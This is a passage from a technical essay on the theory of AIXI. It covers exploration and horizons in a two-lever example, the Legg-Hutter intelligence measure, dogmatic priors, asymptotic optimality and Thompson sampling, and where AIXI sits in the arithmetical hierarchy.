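A single pull of R has an expected payout of only 0.2, half of what L pays for certain. But it also tells the agent which environment it is in. With $m$ cycles left, a first pull of R reveals B with probability 0.2, and the agent then collects 1 in every cycle. With probability 0.8 it reveals A, and the agent goes back to L for the remaining $m-1$ cycles. The expected total is

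$$0.2\,m + 0.8 \times 0.4\,(m-1) = 0.52\,m - 0.32,$$

against $0.4\,m$ for staying with L.

| Cycles left | Try R first | Stay with L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 4.88 | 4.00 |

With three or more cycles left, the agent tries R at once, because waiting a cycle would lower its total reward by 0.12 on average.

The agent experiments because the second maximum in the formula comes after the first average, so its second action can depend on the first payout. The formula contains no separate rule for experimenting and no bonus for learning something new. If the agent had to fix all three actions in advance, its best plan would be L, L, L, with an expected total of 1.20. If it knew the environment before it started, it could expect $0.8 \times 1.2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.56$. The 1.24 lies between these two values. Leike proves that an agent planning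 with a mixture can never expect more than the weighted average of what it could get by knowing each environment, which here is 1.56.

Many practical learning algorithms do need an added rule for exploration. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an agent that directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without simulating the environment or planning. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a fixed probability it acts at random. If this probability is 10 per cent, an agent with two levers pulls the worse one in at least 5 per cent of cycles, however much it has learned. In environment A, the planner pulls R once and never again. (The full AIXI might try R again later, because its mixture also contains programs in which R starts giving rewards after the hundredth pull.) However, random pulls help to give Kim and Lee's agent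 a long-run guarantee that AIXI lacks.

AIXI explores only when it expects to gain from exploring. Suppose that B's program is $d$ bits longer than A's. The same calculation shows that the agent tries R only if it has more than $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2^d$ cycles left. In the example $d$ is 2, so the agent needs at least three cycles. Each extra bit doubles the threshold, so the agent needs 683 cycles if the difference is 10 bits and about 700,000 if it is 20 bits.

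### How far ahead to plan

The horizon can therefore determine whether the agent ever learns what reward R gives. Hutter notes that designers rarely know the lifetime $m$ in advance, because how long people are willing to run an agent depends on how well it performs.

If $m$ grows without limit, the agent may never earn any reward. Suppose an agent can wait, earning nothing, or make a one-time switch to earning 1 per cycle for twice as many cycles as it waited. With a lifetime of $m$, it does best to wait for a third of its life and collect reward for the rest. The longer the lifetime, the longer it waits, and in the limit it waits forever.

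Discounting avoids the limit by giving cycle $t$ a weight $\gamma_t$, with weights that have a finite sum. A lifetime of $m$ is the special case where the weight is the same up to cycle $m$ and 0 afterwards. To compare the options, Leike uses the effective horizon, which is the number of cycles that contain all but a chosen fraction of the remaining weight. If that fraction is one half, the results for an agent in cycle 100 and the same agent in cycle 900 are:

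| Weight of cycle $t$ | Effective horizon at $t=100$ | At $t=900$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal up to cycle 1,000, then 0 | 451 | 51 |
| $0.99^t$ (geometric) | 69 | 69 |
| $1/t^2$ (power) | about 100 | about 900 |

Geometric discounting makes sense if the agent has the same chance of surviving each cycle. In the two-lever example, it makes the agent try R if each cycle's weight is more than 0.625 times the previous cycle's, and stick with L if it is less. Hutter objects that any such factor introduces an arbitrary time scale, about 100 cycles for a factor of 0.99. Under power discounting, the horizon grows with the agent's age. He finds this fairly natural, noting that people seldom plan further ahead than the number of years they have already lived, but he is uneasy about limiting an ideal agent's foresight from the start. He also considers giving cycle $k$ a weight of $2^{-K(k)}$, which makes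 the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function.

All of these schemes attach a fixed weight to each cycle, so how much a given reward matters to the agent never changes. A rule such as "always look two cycles ahead" lacks this property, because a reward three cycles away counts for nothing now and in full one cycle later. With the two levers, an agent following this rule compares 0.72 with 0.80 in every cycle and always pulls L, even though a single trial of R would make up for the lost reward within three cycles.

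*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also states that tasks without a fixed end have no unique best trade-off between early and late rewards, so somebody has to choose one.

### What the designer still has to supply

Hutter describes AIXI as parameter-free, apart from the horizon and what he calls unimportant details. One of those details is the reference machine, on which he concedes that AIXI depends "slightly". This seems fair for a predictor, because data eventually outweigh any preamble. It is harder to accept for an agent, because the designer's choice of machine can determine everything the agent does. Suppose a different machine makes B's program 20 bits longer than A's, and the agent has a lifetime of half a million cycles. The agent will pull L every time, and it will never learn which environment it is in, because L gives a reward of 0.4 in both.

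The designer also chooses the sets of possible actions and percepts. Hutter suggests a set such as all strings of $2^{16}$ bits and expects a choice this simple to introduce no bias.

In AIXI's formula, the reward is a number that the environment's program prints along with the observation. Leike gives the example of a robot whose reward comes either from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal, and he leaves the source of the signal outside his theory. AIXI therefore starts out knowing no more about what earns reward than about anything else in its world, and must learn both from experience. The designer can't write a goal into the formula and can only arrange for the right rewards to arrive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a more general utility function of the history, but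 someone still has to specify that function.

### What the formula takes for granted

Leike assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, because unbounded rewards could add up to infinity and leave no sensible way to compare policies. The range usually doesn't matter, since adding the same constant to every reward changes every policy's total equally. It does matter if the environment can stop producing observations and rewards, because the missing rewards count as 0, which is the worst possible reward on a scale from 0 to 1 but the best on a scale from −1 to 0. Leike therefore claims that rescaling is harmless only for environments whose probabilities add up to one.

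He also assumes that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, which guarantees that a best action exists. If there were infinitely many actions and the $n$th gave a reward of $1 - 1/n$, every action would be worse than the next. The assumption restricts little in practice, because any real machine sends and receives a finite amount of information per cycle.

As in Solomonoff induction, the true environment must also belong to the hypothesis class, here $\mathcal{M}$. Leike defends this assumption by arguing that quantum mechanics and general relativity, as physicists now formulate them, are computable, and that a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information.

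The remaining assumption is that nothing in the environment can change how AIXI chooses its actions. Each program in the mixture only takes actions as input and prints percepts. The later maxima in the formula stand for choices that AIXI has yet to make, and the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2015) describes the assumption as one that AIXI's future selves will go on updating and maximising in the same way until the horizon. This makes AIXI a dualistic agent. Leike considers the assumption accurate for a program that plays chess or a video game, where no move can affect the computer that chose it. A robot's computer, however, is part of the world in which the robot acts.

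## Universal intelligence and the senses in which AIXI is optimal

AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward by its own estimate, as any Bayesian planner does. To call it the most intelligent agent possible is a larger claim, and it needs a scale that ranks other agents too. Legg and Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write this as a sum:

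$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

The sum runs over all computable environments $\mu$. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$ in $\mu$, and the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives more weight to environments with short programs. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, which keeps the totals finite without the need to choose a discount rate.

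On this scale IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it plays superbly in one environment of small weight and fails to exploit even trivial patterns in others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation, and acts at random a tenth of the time, scores higher. The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is. A complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does has a tiny weight, even though it is easy.

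Legg and Hutter also distinguish intelligence from success. Suppose someone lays twenty 10-dollar notes on a table and offers them one at a time. A player who says "yes" gets the note, and a player who says "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say "yes", but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says it this time. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

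### A top score by construction

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version of the measure with discounted rewards and AIXI's own class of environments. If $w_\nu$ is the weight of environment $\nu$ and $\xi$ is the universal mixture, then

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi.$$

The weighted average of a policy's expected rewards equals its expected reward in the mixture. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest expected reward in the mixture, so it gets the highest score. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. The top score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Whether the score shows intelligence depends on whether the measure captures what people mean by the word.

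In the two-lever example, L always gives 0.4, while R gives 0 in environment A and 1 in environment B, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Over ten cycles, three policies earn the following:

| Policy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| Always R | 0 | 10.0 | 2.00 |
| Try R once, then keep the better lever | 3.6 | 10.0 | 4.88 |

If A and B are the only candidate environments, AIXI's rule picks the third policy because it has the best average, although always pulling L earns more in A. *From AGI to ASI* describes the full AIXI in the same way. Other agents may earn more in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. This property is called Bayes-optimality. An agent with a different prior can also be Bayes-optimal under that prior.

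The lowest score on the scale belongs to a variant of AIXI that minimises expected reward, and reaching it takes as much skill as scoring well. A lookup table can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if it stores AIXI's actions for enough cycles that discounting makes the remaining cycles negligible.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property involves no averaging. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a car driven by AIXI. Nobody would want to ride in it, but Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

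In the table, "always R" fails the test because the third policy earns as much in B and more in A. We can add an environment D, where the first pull of R gives 0. A second pull of R straight afterwards gives 1 in that cycle and every later one, and any other choice gives 0 forever. Over ten cycles, "always R" earns 9 in D and the third policy earns 0, so the third policy no longer does at least as well as "always R" in every environment.

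Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy and any rival, there is an environment in which the policy does better. They take a history after which the two policies act differently and construct an environment that reproduces it. If the agent then takes the policy's action, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step, and if it takes any other action, it receives 0 at every later step. The environment's program has to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy is not. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including one that never does anything, so AIXI's Pareto optimality is no evidence that it acts well.

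### A prior that keeps AIXI on one lever

Bayes-optimality does exclude most policies, but which ones it excludes depends on the prior. Suppose the two-lever agent also considers an environment C. In C, lever L gives 0.4 as long as the agent has never pulled R. The first pull of R gives 0, and so does every later cycle, whichever lever the agent pulls. Let $c$ be C's share of the prior, with A and B dividing the rest four to one as before. Over $m$ cycles, an agent that tries R first can expect

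$$(1-c)(0.52\,m - 0.32),$$

against $0.4\,m$ for staying with L. When $m$ is large, R comes out ahead only if $0.52(1-c)$ is greater than 0.4, which requires $c$ to be less than 3/13. If C has a share of 3/13 or more, no lifetime is long enough to make R worth trying.

An unfavourable machine that only lengthens B's program is less harmful, because a long enough life makes up for it. Here no life is long enough, because L gives 0.4 in all three environments. Pulling it never provides evidence against C, so C keeps whatever share the prior gave it. If the true environment is B, the agent goes on collecting 0.4 per cycle when it could have had 1.

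Changing the length of C's program by one bit can determine whether the agent ever tries R. If A's program is 2 bits long and B's and C's are each 4 bits, C's share is 1/6, and the agent tries R if it has at least nine cycles left. If C's program is 3 bits long instead, its share is 2/7, and the agent never tries R.

Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* does the same for any computable policy $\pi$. They define an environment that behaves exactly like the usual mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives zero reward for ever after the first deviation. They then combine this environment with $\xi$ in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and positive. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both components predict the same percepts, so the ratio never changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a deviation is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. AIXI therefore follows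 $\pi$ as long as it expects a value above $\varepsilon$ from doing so. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, it can abandon $\pi$ only when it expects no more than 1 per cent of the maximum value from continuing.

With such a prior, AIXI can fail at tasks far simpler than the ones people built the theory for. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI then also averages 1/3, and tossing a coin would do better. (An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes, because later punishment can't deter it.)

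The intelligence measure depends just as heavily on the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a scale defined by an ordinary machine. Changing the machine that defines the scale, but not AIXI itself, can give AIXI a score of almost 0 and other policies scores of almost 1. One way to do this is to give nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action forfeits all reward. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine gives it a score very close to the maximum.

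Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a change of machine can reorder agents, but expected it to matter little for very intelligent ones if the machines were simple. The 2015 results don't refute that, because nobody would choose a dogmatic machine by accident. Leike and Hutter themselves call their machines unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. Requiring short preambles doesn't exclude dogmatic machines. For $\varepsilon = 1/1000$, a dogmatic machine needs only a ten-bit preamble to imitate a standard machine. The preamble in the other direction has to describe the standard machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, but needn't be long if $\pi$ is "do nothing". Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, using a stationary probability distribution over all of them, but no such distribution exists.

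### What experience can repair

Perhaps the prior matters only early on, and experience corrects it later. The earliest result on this question concerns *self-optimising* policies, whose value approaches the best possible value in every environment of a given class. Hutter proved in 2002 that if a class has any self-optimising policy, the Bayesian agent whose mixture covers that class is self-optimising too.

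Suppose some policy's shortfall from the optimum shrinks to zero in every environment. Its average shortfall, weighted by the agent's current beliefs, then shrinks to zero too. The Bayesian agent has the smallest average shortfall of all policies, so its average must also shrink to zero. Since no shortfall can be negative, the agent's shortfall in the true environment must shrink to zero as well, provided that its belief in that environment doesn't approach zero.

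*Universal Intelligence* concludes that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, and lists prediction, classification, slot-machine problems and certain environments where every mistake is reversible. This overstates the theorem, which applies only to classes of environments that have a self-optimising policy. Leike and Hutter point out that the class of all computable environments has no such policy. Environments A and B show how a class can lack one. Kim and Lee's definition of self-optimisation allows the history to come from another policy. A history from an agent that only ever pulled L fits A and B equally well. L is the best choice in A and R in B, so no policy can be optimal in both.

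A more modest demand is *asymptotic optimality*. It compares the agent only with what it could still achieve from its present position, and only on histories that the agent itself produces:

$$V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0.$$

Here $V_\mu^*$ is the best possible value in the true environment $\mu$, and $h_t$ is the history at cycle $t$. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) distinguishes two grades of optimality. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to go to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of the gap's running average, so the agent may keep exploring forever at longer and longer intervals.

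Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was at least weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how a Bayesian agent can give up exploring too soon. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky action gives a reward of 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the risky action never giving a reward, 1/4 to it giving one from the beginning, and the rest to later starting points. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875.

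Suppose that the agent also tries the risky action in cycle 100 and gets nothing. "Never" now has a probability of 102/103. Given these beliefs, another try is worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from playing safe, and this comparison stays the same however long the agent waits, so it doesn't try again. If the risky action starts to give reward in cycle 1,000, the agent will never find out, and will lose half of the available reward from then on. This can happen without a zero-reward trap or a dogmatic prior.

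### Thompson sampling

The remedy is to explore more than expected reward justifies. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adapts Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs. For one effective horizon it acts as if that environment were the true one, then draws again.

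Suppose C's program has 3 bits, so that A, B and C have probabilities of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. AIXI never pulls R. A Thompson sampler pulls R as soon as it draws B, and the chance that it hasn't pulled R after 20 draws is below 5 per cent.

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero in every environment of the class. If the prior gives the true environment some weight, it can delay the agent but can't trap it permanently. The agent's belief in the true environment never fades to zero, so the agent keeps drawing that environment and behaving optimally for a while. When the agent draws an environment that overstates the available reward, it earns less than expected, and that environment loses weight. Environments that understate the reward also lose weight, Leike explains, because the agent earns more than they predict when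 it follows a good policy.

Other agents achieve similar results by seeking information. BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold, and is weakly asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon stays bounded. The 2011 paper had shown that no deterministic policy can achieve this. A deterministic agent must occasionally begin a long stretch of exploration in which it is certain to lose reward, so it repeatedly falls short of the optimal value. Inq explores at random with a probability that falls to zero, so its expected loss also falls to zero.

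None of these guarantees covers *regret*, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Leike and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than time, but their proof assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. C allows no recovery, so an agent that pulls R there loses 0.4 in every cycle from then on.

### The cost of trying everything

A Thompson sampler in C will eventually pull R with probability 1, because it keeps drawing B until it pulls R. From then on it earns nothing, but no other policy could earn more, so the agent counts as asymptotically optimal. The 2019 paper on Inq likewise describes an agent that kills itself in the first cycle as "asymptotically optimal, but not very useful".

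Cohen and colleagues show that this holds more generally. They prove that if the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, then with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. In particular, the agent is either destroyed at some point or ends up unable to bring about its own destruction.

The proof rests on a lemma that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it tried some course of action only seven times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth try, then gives maximal reward forever. The agent would act identically there and miss the reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. If each try carries even a small fixed chance of destruction, an endless series of tries makes destruction certain. An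 agent that takes a one-in-a-thousand risk 10,000 times has about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving.

Cohen and colleagues call the alternative to destruction incapacitation, and it is hardly better for a capable agent. They note that psychiatric hospitals worry about patients with pens because even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm. A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Neither theorem gives a time by which the agent is destroyed or incapacitated, so it might still work well for a few centuries first. But the results do count against asymptotic optimality as an ideal. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, which meant giving up on asymptotic optimality. By the same standard, they consider it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring.

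They propose an agent called Mentee, which plans like a Bayesian but leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. If its horizon is bounded and its prior gives some weight to the mentor's actual policy, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. This is safe only if the mentor avoids disasters, and Mentee isn't guaranteed to do better than the mentor.

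### A guarantee without a model of the environment

Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and Mentee all maintain hypotheses about the environment. AIQI, Kim and Lee's agent that predicts the total reward after each action directly, does not. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is *strong asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal*: with probability 1, the gap between its value and the best possible value is at most $\varepsilon$ in the limit. The theorem holds for a discount factor $\gamma$, any tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero and any chosen class of environments, under these conditions:

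| Setting | Condition | If $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a random action | at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | at most 1 in 10,000 |
| Number of levels to which it rounds total reward | at least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | at least 10,000 |
| Number of cycles $H$ over which it predicts reward | enough to leave at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ of the weight to later cycles | 917 |
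| Interval $N$ between total rewards in its record | at least $H+\log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | at least 1,307 |

The interval is necessary because the agent learns the total for the next 917 cycles only once they are over.

The theorem also assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's list of predictors includes the correct one for every environment in the class. This assumption is circular and not easy to satisfy, because the correct predictor depends on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee rely on an existing construction, reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs with access to the same device.

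No deterministic policy, AIXI included, can meet this standard for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. AIQI also comes close to AIXI's own standard, since its expected reward in the mixture is eventually within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. But AIQI can't learn as well from other agents' experience. It learns from another agent's history which actions led to the most reward given what that agent did next, and these may be wrong for an agent that would have acted differently afterwards. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to be self-optimising even where a self-optimising policy exists.

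AIQI isn't safe in C either. It never stops taking random actions, so it would certainly pull R eventually, though with the settings in the table it could do so as rarely as once in 20,000 cycles.

### Most intelligent by whose prior?

*From AGI to ASI*, to which Hutter, Legg and Orseau contributed, uses AIXI as the endpoint of the Legg-Hutter scale of machine intelligence. It uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that could, for instance, reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Both terms refer informally to regions of the scale, and even the most powerful ASI can approach AIXI but not reach it.

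AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison is with a method for training models, given the same data, rather than with a model that has already been trained. A specialised method may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, but AIXI must eventually win as the benchmark widens towards all computable tasks. This follows from the definition of AIXI, because the widened benchmark becomes the average that AIXI maximises.

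*From AGI to ASI* also states that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. But with a 3-bit program for C, the two-lever agent never explores, even though it is uncertain, with probabilities of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. Elsewhere, the paper concedes that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in ours, and that the choice of reference machine may have practical effects.

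Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both nontrivial and objective, and that it is a relative theory of intelligence. This seems right because, although there is a most intelligent agent for each reference machine, mathematics alone doesn't determine which machine to use.

The relative claim is still meaningful. Thompson sampling and Inq overcome a bad prior by eventually trying everything, including fatal actions. An agent that avoids a fatal lever without having pulled it must have got its caution from its prior or from another agent's experience. If B is the true environment, the same caution lowers its reward by 0.6 per cycle. Any agent meant to survive in a world with traps must therefore depend to some extent on its prior.

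Other agents' experience can at least narrow the choice. *From AGI to ASI* suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources, which could help AIXI a great deal. If its history included a single pull of R by another agent, followed by any reward, that would rule out C. But the full class of environments would still contain one in which the second pull of R is fatal.

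## How uncomputable AIXI is, and its computable versions

AIXI's formula fixes an action for every history, but no program can compute that action in general, because the formula's probabilities come from a sum over all programs, including programs that may or may not print anything more. With known probabilities and a fixed lifetime, planning is a finite calculation, however long, like the search for a perfect chess move.

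### Approaching the Solomonoff prior from below

In the three-program example, one program prints only zeros (weight 8/32), one repeats 01 (2/32) and one repeats 0001 (1/32). Suppose a fourth program, with weight 4/32, has printed a single 0 so far and is still computing. The first and third programs print 000, so this string has a weight of at least 9/32. If the fourth program goes on to print two more zeros, the weight rises to 13/32. It could still do so after a million steps without printing anything, and a method that could always tell whether such a program will print the zeros would solve the halting problem.

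Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, define a version of the prior that a computer can evaluate. Apart from a cap on the length of the output, it is

$$M_{s,L}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L,\;U^s(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U^s(p)$ is what program $p$ has printed after $s$ steps. Raising the limit on steps or on program length can only add programs to the sum. The value therefore climbs towards $M(x)$ and never falls back, which is what makes the Solomonoff prior lower semicomputable.

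Putnam's construction for defeating a computable predictor also proves that no method computes $M$ exactly. If one did, some program of length $\ell$ could use it to print, at every step, the symbol that is less likely under $M$. Each symbol would at least halve the value $M$ assigns to the output, so that value would be below $2^{-\ell}$ after $\ell+1$ symbols. But $M$ assigns at least $2^{-\ell}$ to anything that a program of length $\ell$ prints, so no such method exists.

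Predictions are harder to approximate than the prior because they are ratios. Before the fourth program prints its second 0, the estimated probability that another 0 follows 00 is 9/9, or 1. When it does, the estimate drops to 9/13. If the program then prints a third 0, the estimate returns to 1. The estimates still converge, because the numerator and denominator both do, but they can rise or fall along the way.

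### "There exists" and "for all"

Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to sort uncomputable problems into levels by "degree of uncomputability" (Hadzilacos, 2025, *The arithmetic hierarchy*).

The classification starts from questions that a program can settle, such as whether program $p$ has stopped by step $t$. "$p$ stops" means that *there exists* such a $t$, which running $p$ can confirm but never refute. "$p$ never stops" is a statement about *all* $t$, so the reverse is true. Harder questions alternate "there exists" and "for all". For example, "$p$ stops on every input" means that for all inputs there exists a $t$ by which $p$ has stopped, and in general no finite amount of running $p$ can confirm or refute it.

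A statement with $n$ alternating quantifiers is $\Sigma_n$ if it begins with "there exists" and $\Pi_n$ if it begins with "for all". A statement that can be written in both forms is $\Delta_n$.

| Level | Form | Example | What an ordinary program can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1$ | Both $\Sigma_1$ and $\Pi_1$ | $p$ stops within 1,000 steps | The right answer |
| $\Sigma_1$ | There exists | $p$ stops | Confirmation, if true |
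| $\Pi_1$ | For all | $p$ never stops | Refutation, if false |
| $\Delta_2$ | Both $\Sigma_2$ and $\Pi_2$ | $K(x)$ is an even number | A guess that eventually stops changing and is right |
| $\Pi_2$ | For all … there exists | $p$ stops on every input | In general, not even that |

The $\Delta_2$ problems, also called limit computable, are those a program could solve with an oracle that reports whether any given program stops. An ordinary program can stand in for the oracle by first answering "doesn't stop", running the program in question in the background, and correcting the answer if it stops. Each answer needs at most one correction, so a calculation that asks finitely many questions eventually settles on a result, although there is no general way to tell whether the last correction has already been made. For problems beyond $\Delta_2$, the corrections may go on forever.

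Leike and Hutter, in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call such a program an anytime algorithm, because one can interrupt it at any moment and take its current answer. They hold that an ideal agent must be limit computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. This requirement is modest, because it demands convergence but sets no limit on how long that takes. An ideal agent that meets it may still be far beyond any machine that people will build.

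### Ties and surviving forever

Leike and Hutter place AIXI in the hierarchy by turning its policy into yes-or-no questions about whether it takes a given action after a given history. For any single lifetime, AIXI's behaviour fits in a finite table, so some program contains the right table, even if nobody can find out which one. The interesting question is therefore whether one procedure can handle every lifetime $m$.

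The first obstacle is a tie between actions. Suppose levers L and R both have a value of exactly 0.4, and the successive estimates for R are 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4 from alternate sides. The estimates converge, but the lever that looks better changes at every step. Either lever would do, but it is hard to find out that their values are equal, and this raises the upper bound on the problem by one level.

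An agent that accepts any action within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this obstacle. It can keep its current choice until another action looks better by more than $\varepsilon/2$. Once the estimates have nearly converged, every further switch is to an action that really is better, so the switching must end. Leike and Hutter add that $\varepsilon$ can shrink towards zero at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little.

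The second obstacle comes from environments that stop responding. With an endless horizon, Hutter's original formulas count only rewards from environments that go on forever. Leike and Hutter call this way of adding up rewards the *iterative* value function. An agent using it would prefer a reward of 0.01 from an environment that continues forever but gives no further reward to a reward of 1 from an environment that then ends.

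This value function is also hard to compute. More running time can only raise the estimate, by finding more programs that fit a future, but a longer horizon lowers it by removing programs that stop producing output. "The value exceeds $q$" then means that for every horizon there are a longer one and a running time at which the estimate exceeds $q$, which is a $\Pi_2$ statement. The *recursive* value function counts each reward when it arrives, so if rewards are never negative, a longer horizon can only raise the total. More running time can also only raise it, and dividing the total by the probability of the history so far gives a limit-computable value.

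| Agent | Value function | Horizon | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Iterative | Endless, discounted | At most $\Delta_4$; $\Pi_2$-hard | At most $\Delta_3$; $\Pi_2$-hard |
| AIXI | Iterative | Fixed lifetime | At most $\Delta_3$; $\Sigma_1$-hard | At most $\Delta_2$; $\Sigma_1$-hard |
| AIXI | Recursive | Either | At most $\Delta_3$; $\Sigma_1$-hard | At most $\Delta_2$; $\Sigma_1$-hard |
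| AImu | Either | Either | At most $\Delta_2$ | At most $\Delta_1$ |

"At most" marks an upper bound, meaning that some version of the agent is no harder to compute than the stated level. "Hard" marks a lower bound, so anyone who could consult the agent could answer every question at that level. Leike and Hutter's main result, an upper bound, is that AIXI with the recursive value function is limit computable, even with an endless horizon, if it may fall short of the optimum by $\varepsilon$. AImu, which knows its environment, is computable to within $\varepsilon$ if the environment never stops responding and the discounting is computable. Comparing the two agents confirms that AIXI's uncomputability comes from the universal mixture.

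The hardness results for AIXI hold only for reference machines built for the purpose. On one of them, the agent sometimes sees a signal that stands for a number $n$. It can then take a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle, or gamble. The gamble gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle if program $n$ stops, and otherwise the environment ends. The two choices always differ in value by at least 1/8, so even an agent that is only guaranteed to come within 1/9 of the optimal value has to choose correctly, and its choice reveals whether program $n$ stops.

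Leike and Hutter write in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable. Their bounds establish this for the iterative value function with discounting, on some reference machines. With the recursive value function, the exact optimum lies between $\Sigma_1$-hard and $\Delta_3$, which leaves open whether it is limit computable. The weaker result that no version of AIXI is computable holds for every reference machine.

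### A mixture in which every program keeps printing

One could try to remove the silent programs from the prior instead of changing the value function. Leike and Hutter report that this makes matters worse. The prior that keeps only programs with endless output is not limit computable, at least on certain reference machines.

Hutter and Muchnik had conjectured that one mixture containing only the computable probability rules whose probabilities add up to one, and all of them, is not limit computable. The obstacle is that no program can tell which programs define such rules. *An Anytime Algorithm for Mixing the Computable Measures* (Wyeth, 2026), written with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter and not yet peer reviewed, presents a way around this obstacle.

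Wyeth's algorithm turns every program into a proper rule without having to determine whether the program already defines one. It runs each program to get estimates for more and more strings, at increasing precision, and checks that the estimates are consistent. If they are inconsistent, or if the program takes too long, the algorithm stops and completes the partial list into a proper rule by a fixed procedure. With more running time, it gets more estimates from slow programs. In the limit, a program that defines a proper rule keeps that rule, and any other program ends up with a proper rule that agrees with the finitely many estimates that passed the check.

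The resulting predictions are limit computable, like those of the Solomonoff prior, and over the long run they are nearly as good as those of any computable predictor. Wyeth argues that this alternative undermines the idea that the Solomonoff prior is the one natural choice. Using it would also mean that AIXI doesn't have to handle environments that end. However, the Solomonoff prior predicts better on some infinite sequences.

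*The Arithmetic Hierarchy of Real Functions* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2026) extends the arithmetic hierarchy to functions of real numbers. This classification helps to establish whether an agent's value function, which combines probabilities by sums and products, is harder to compute than the probabilities themselves.

### AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

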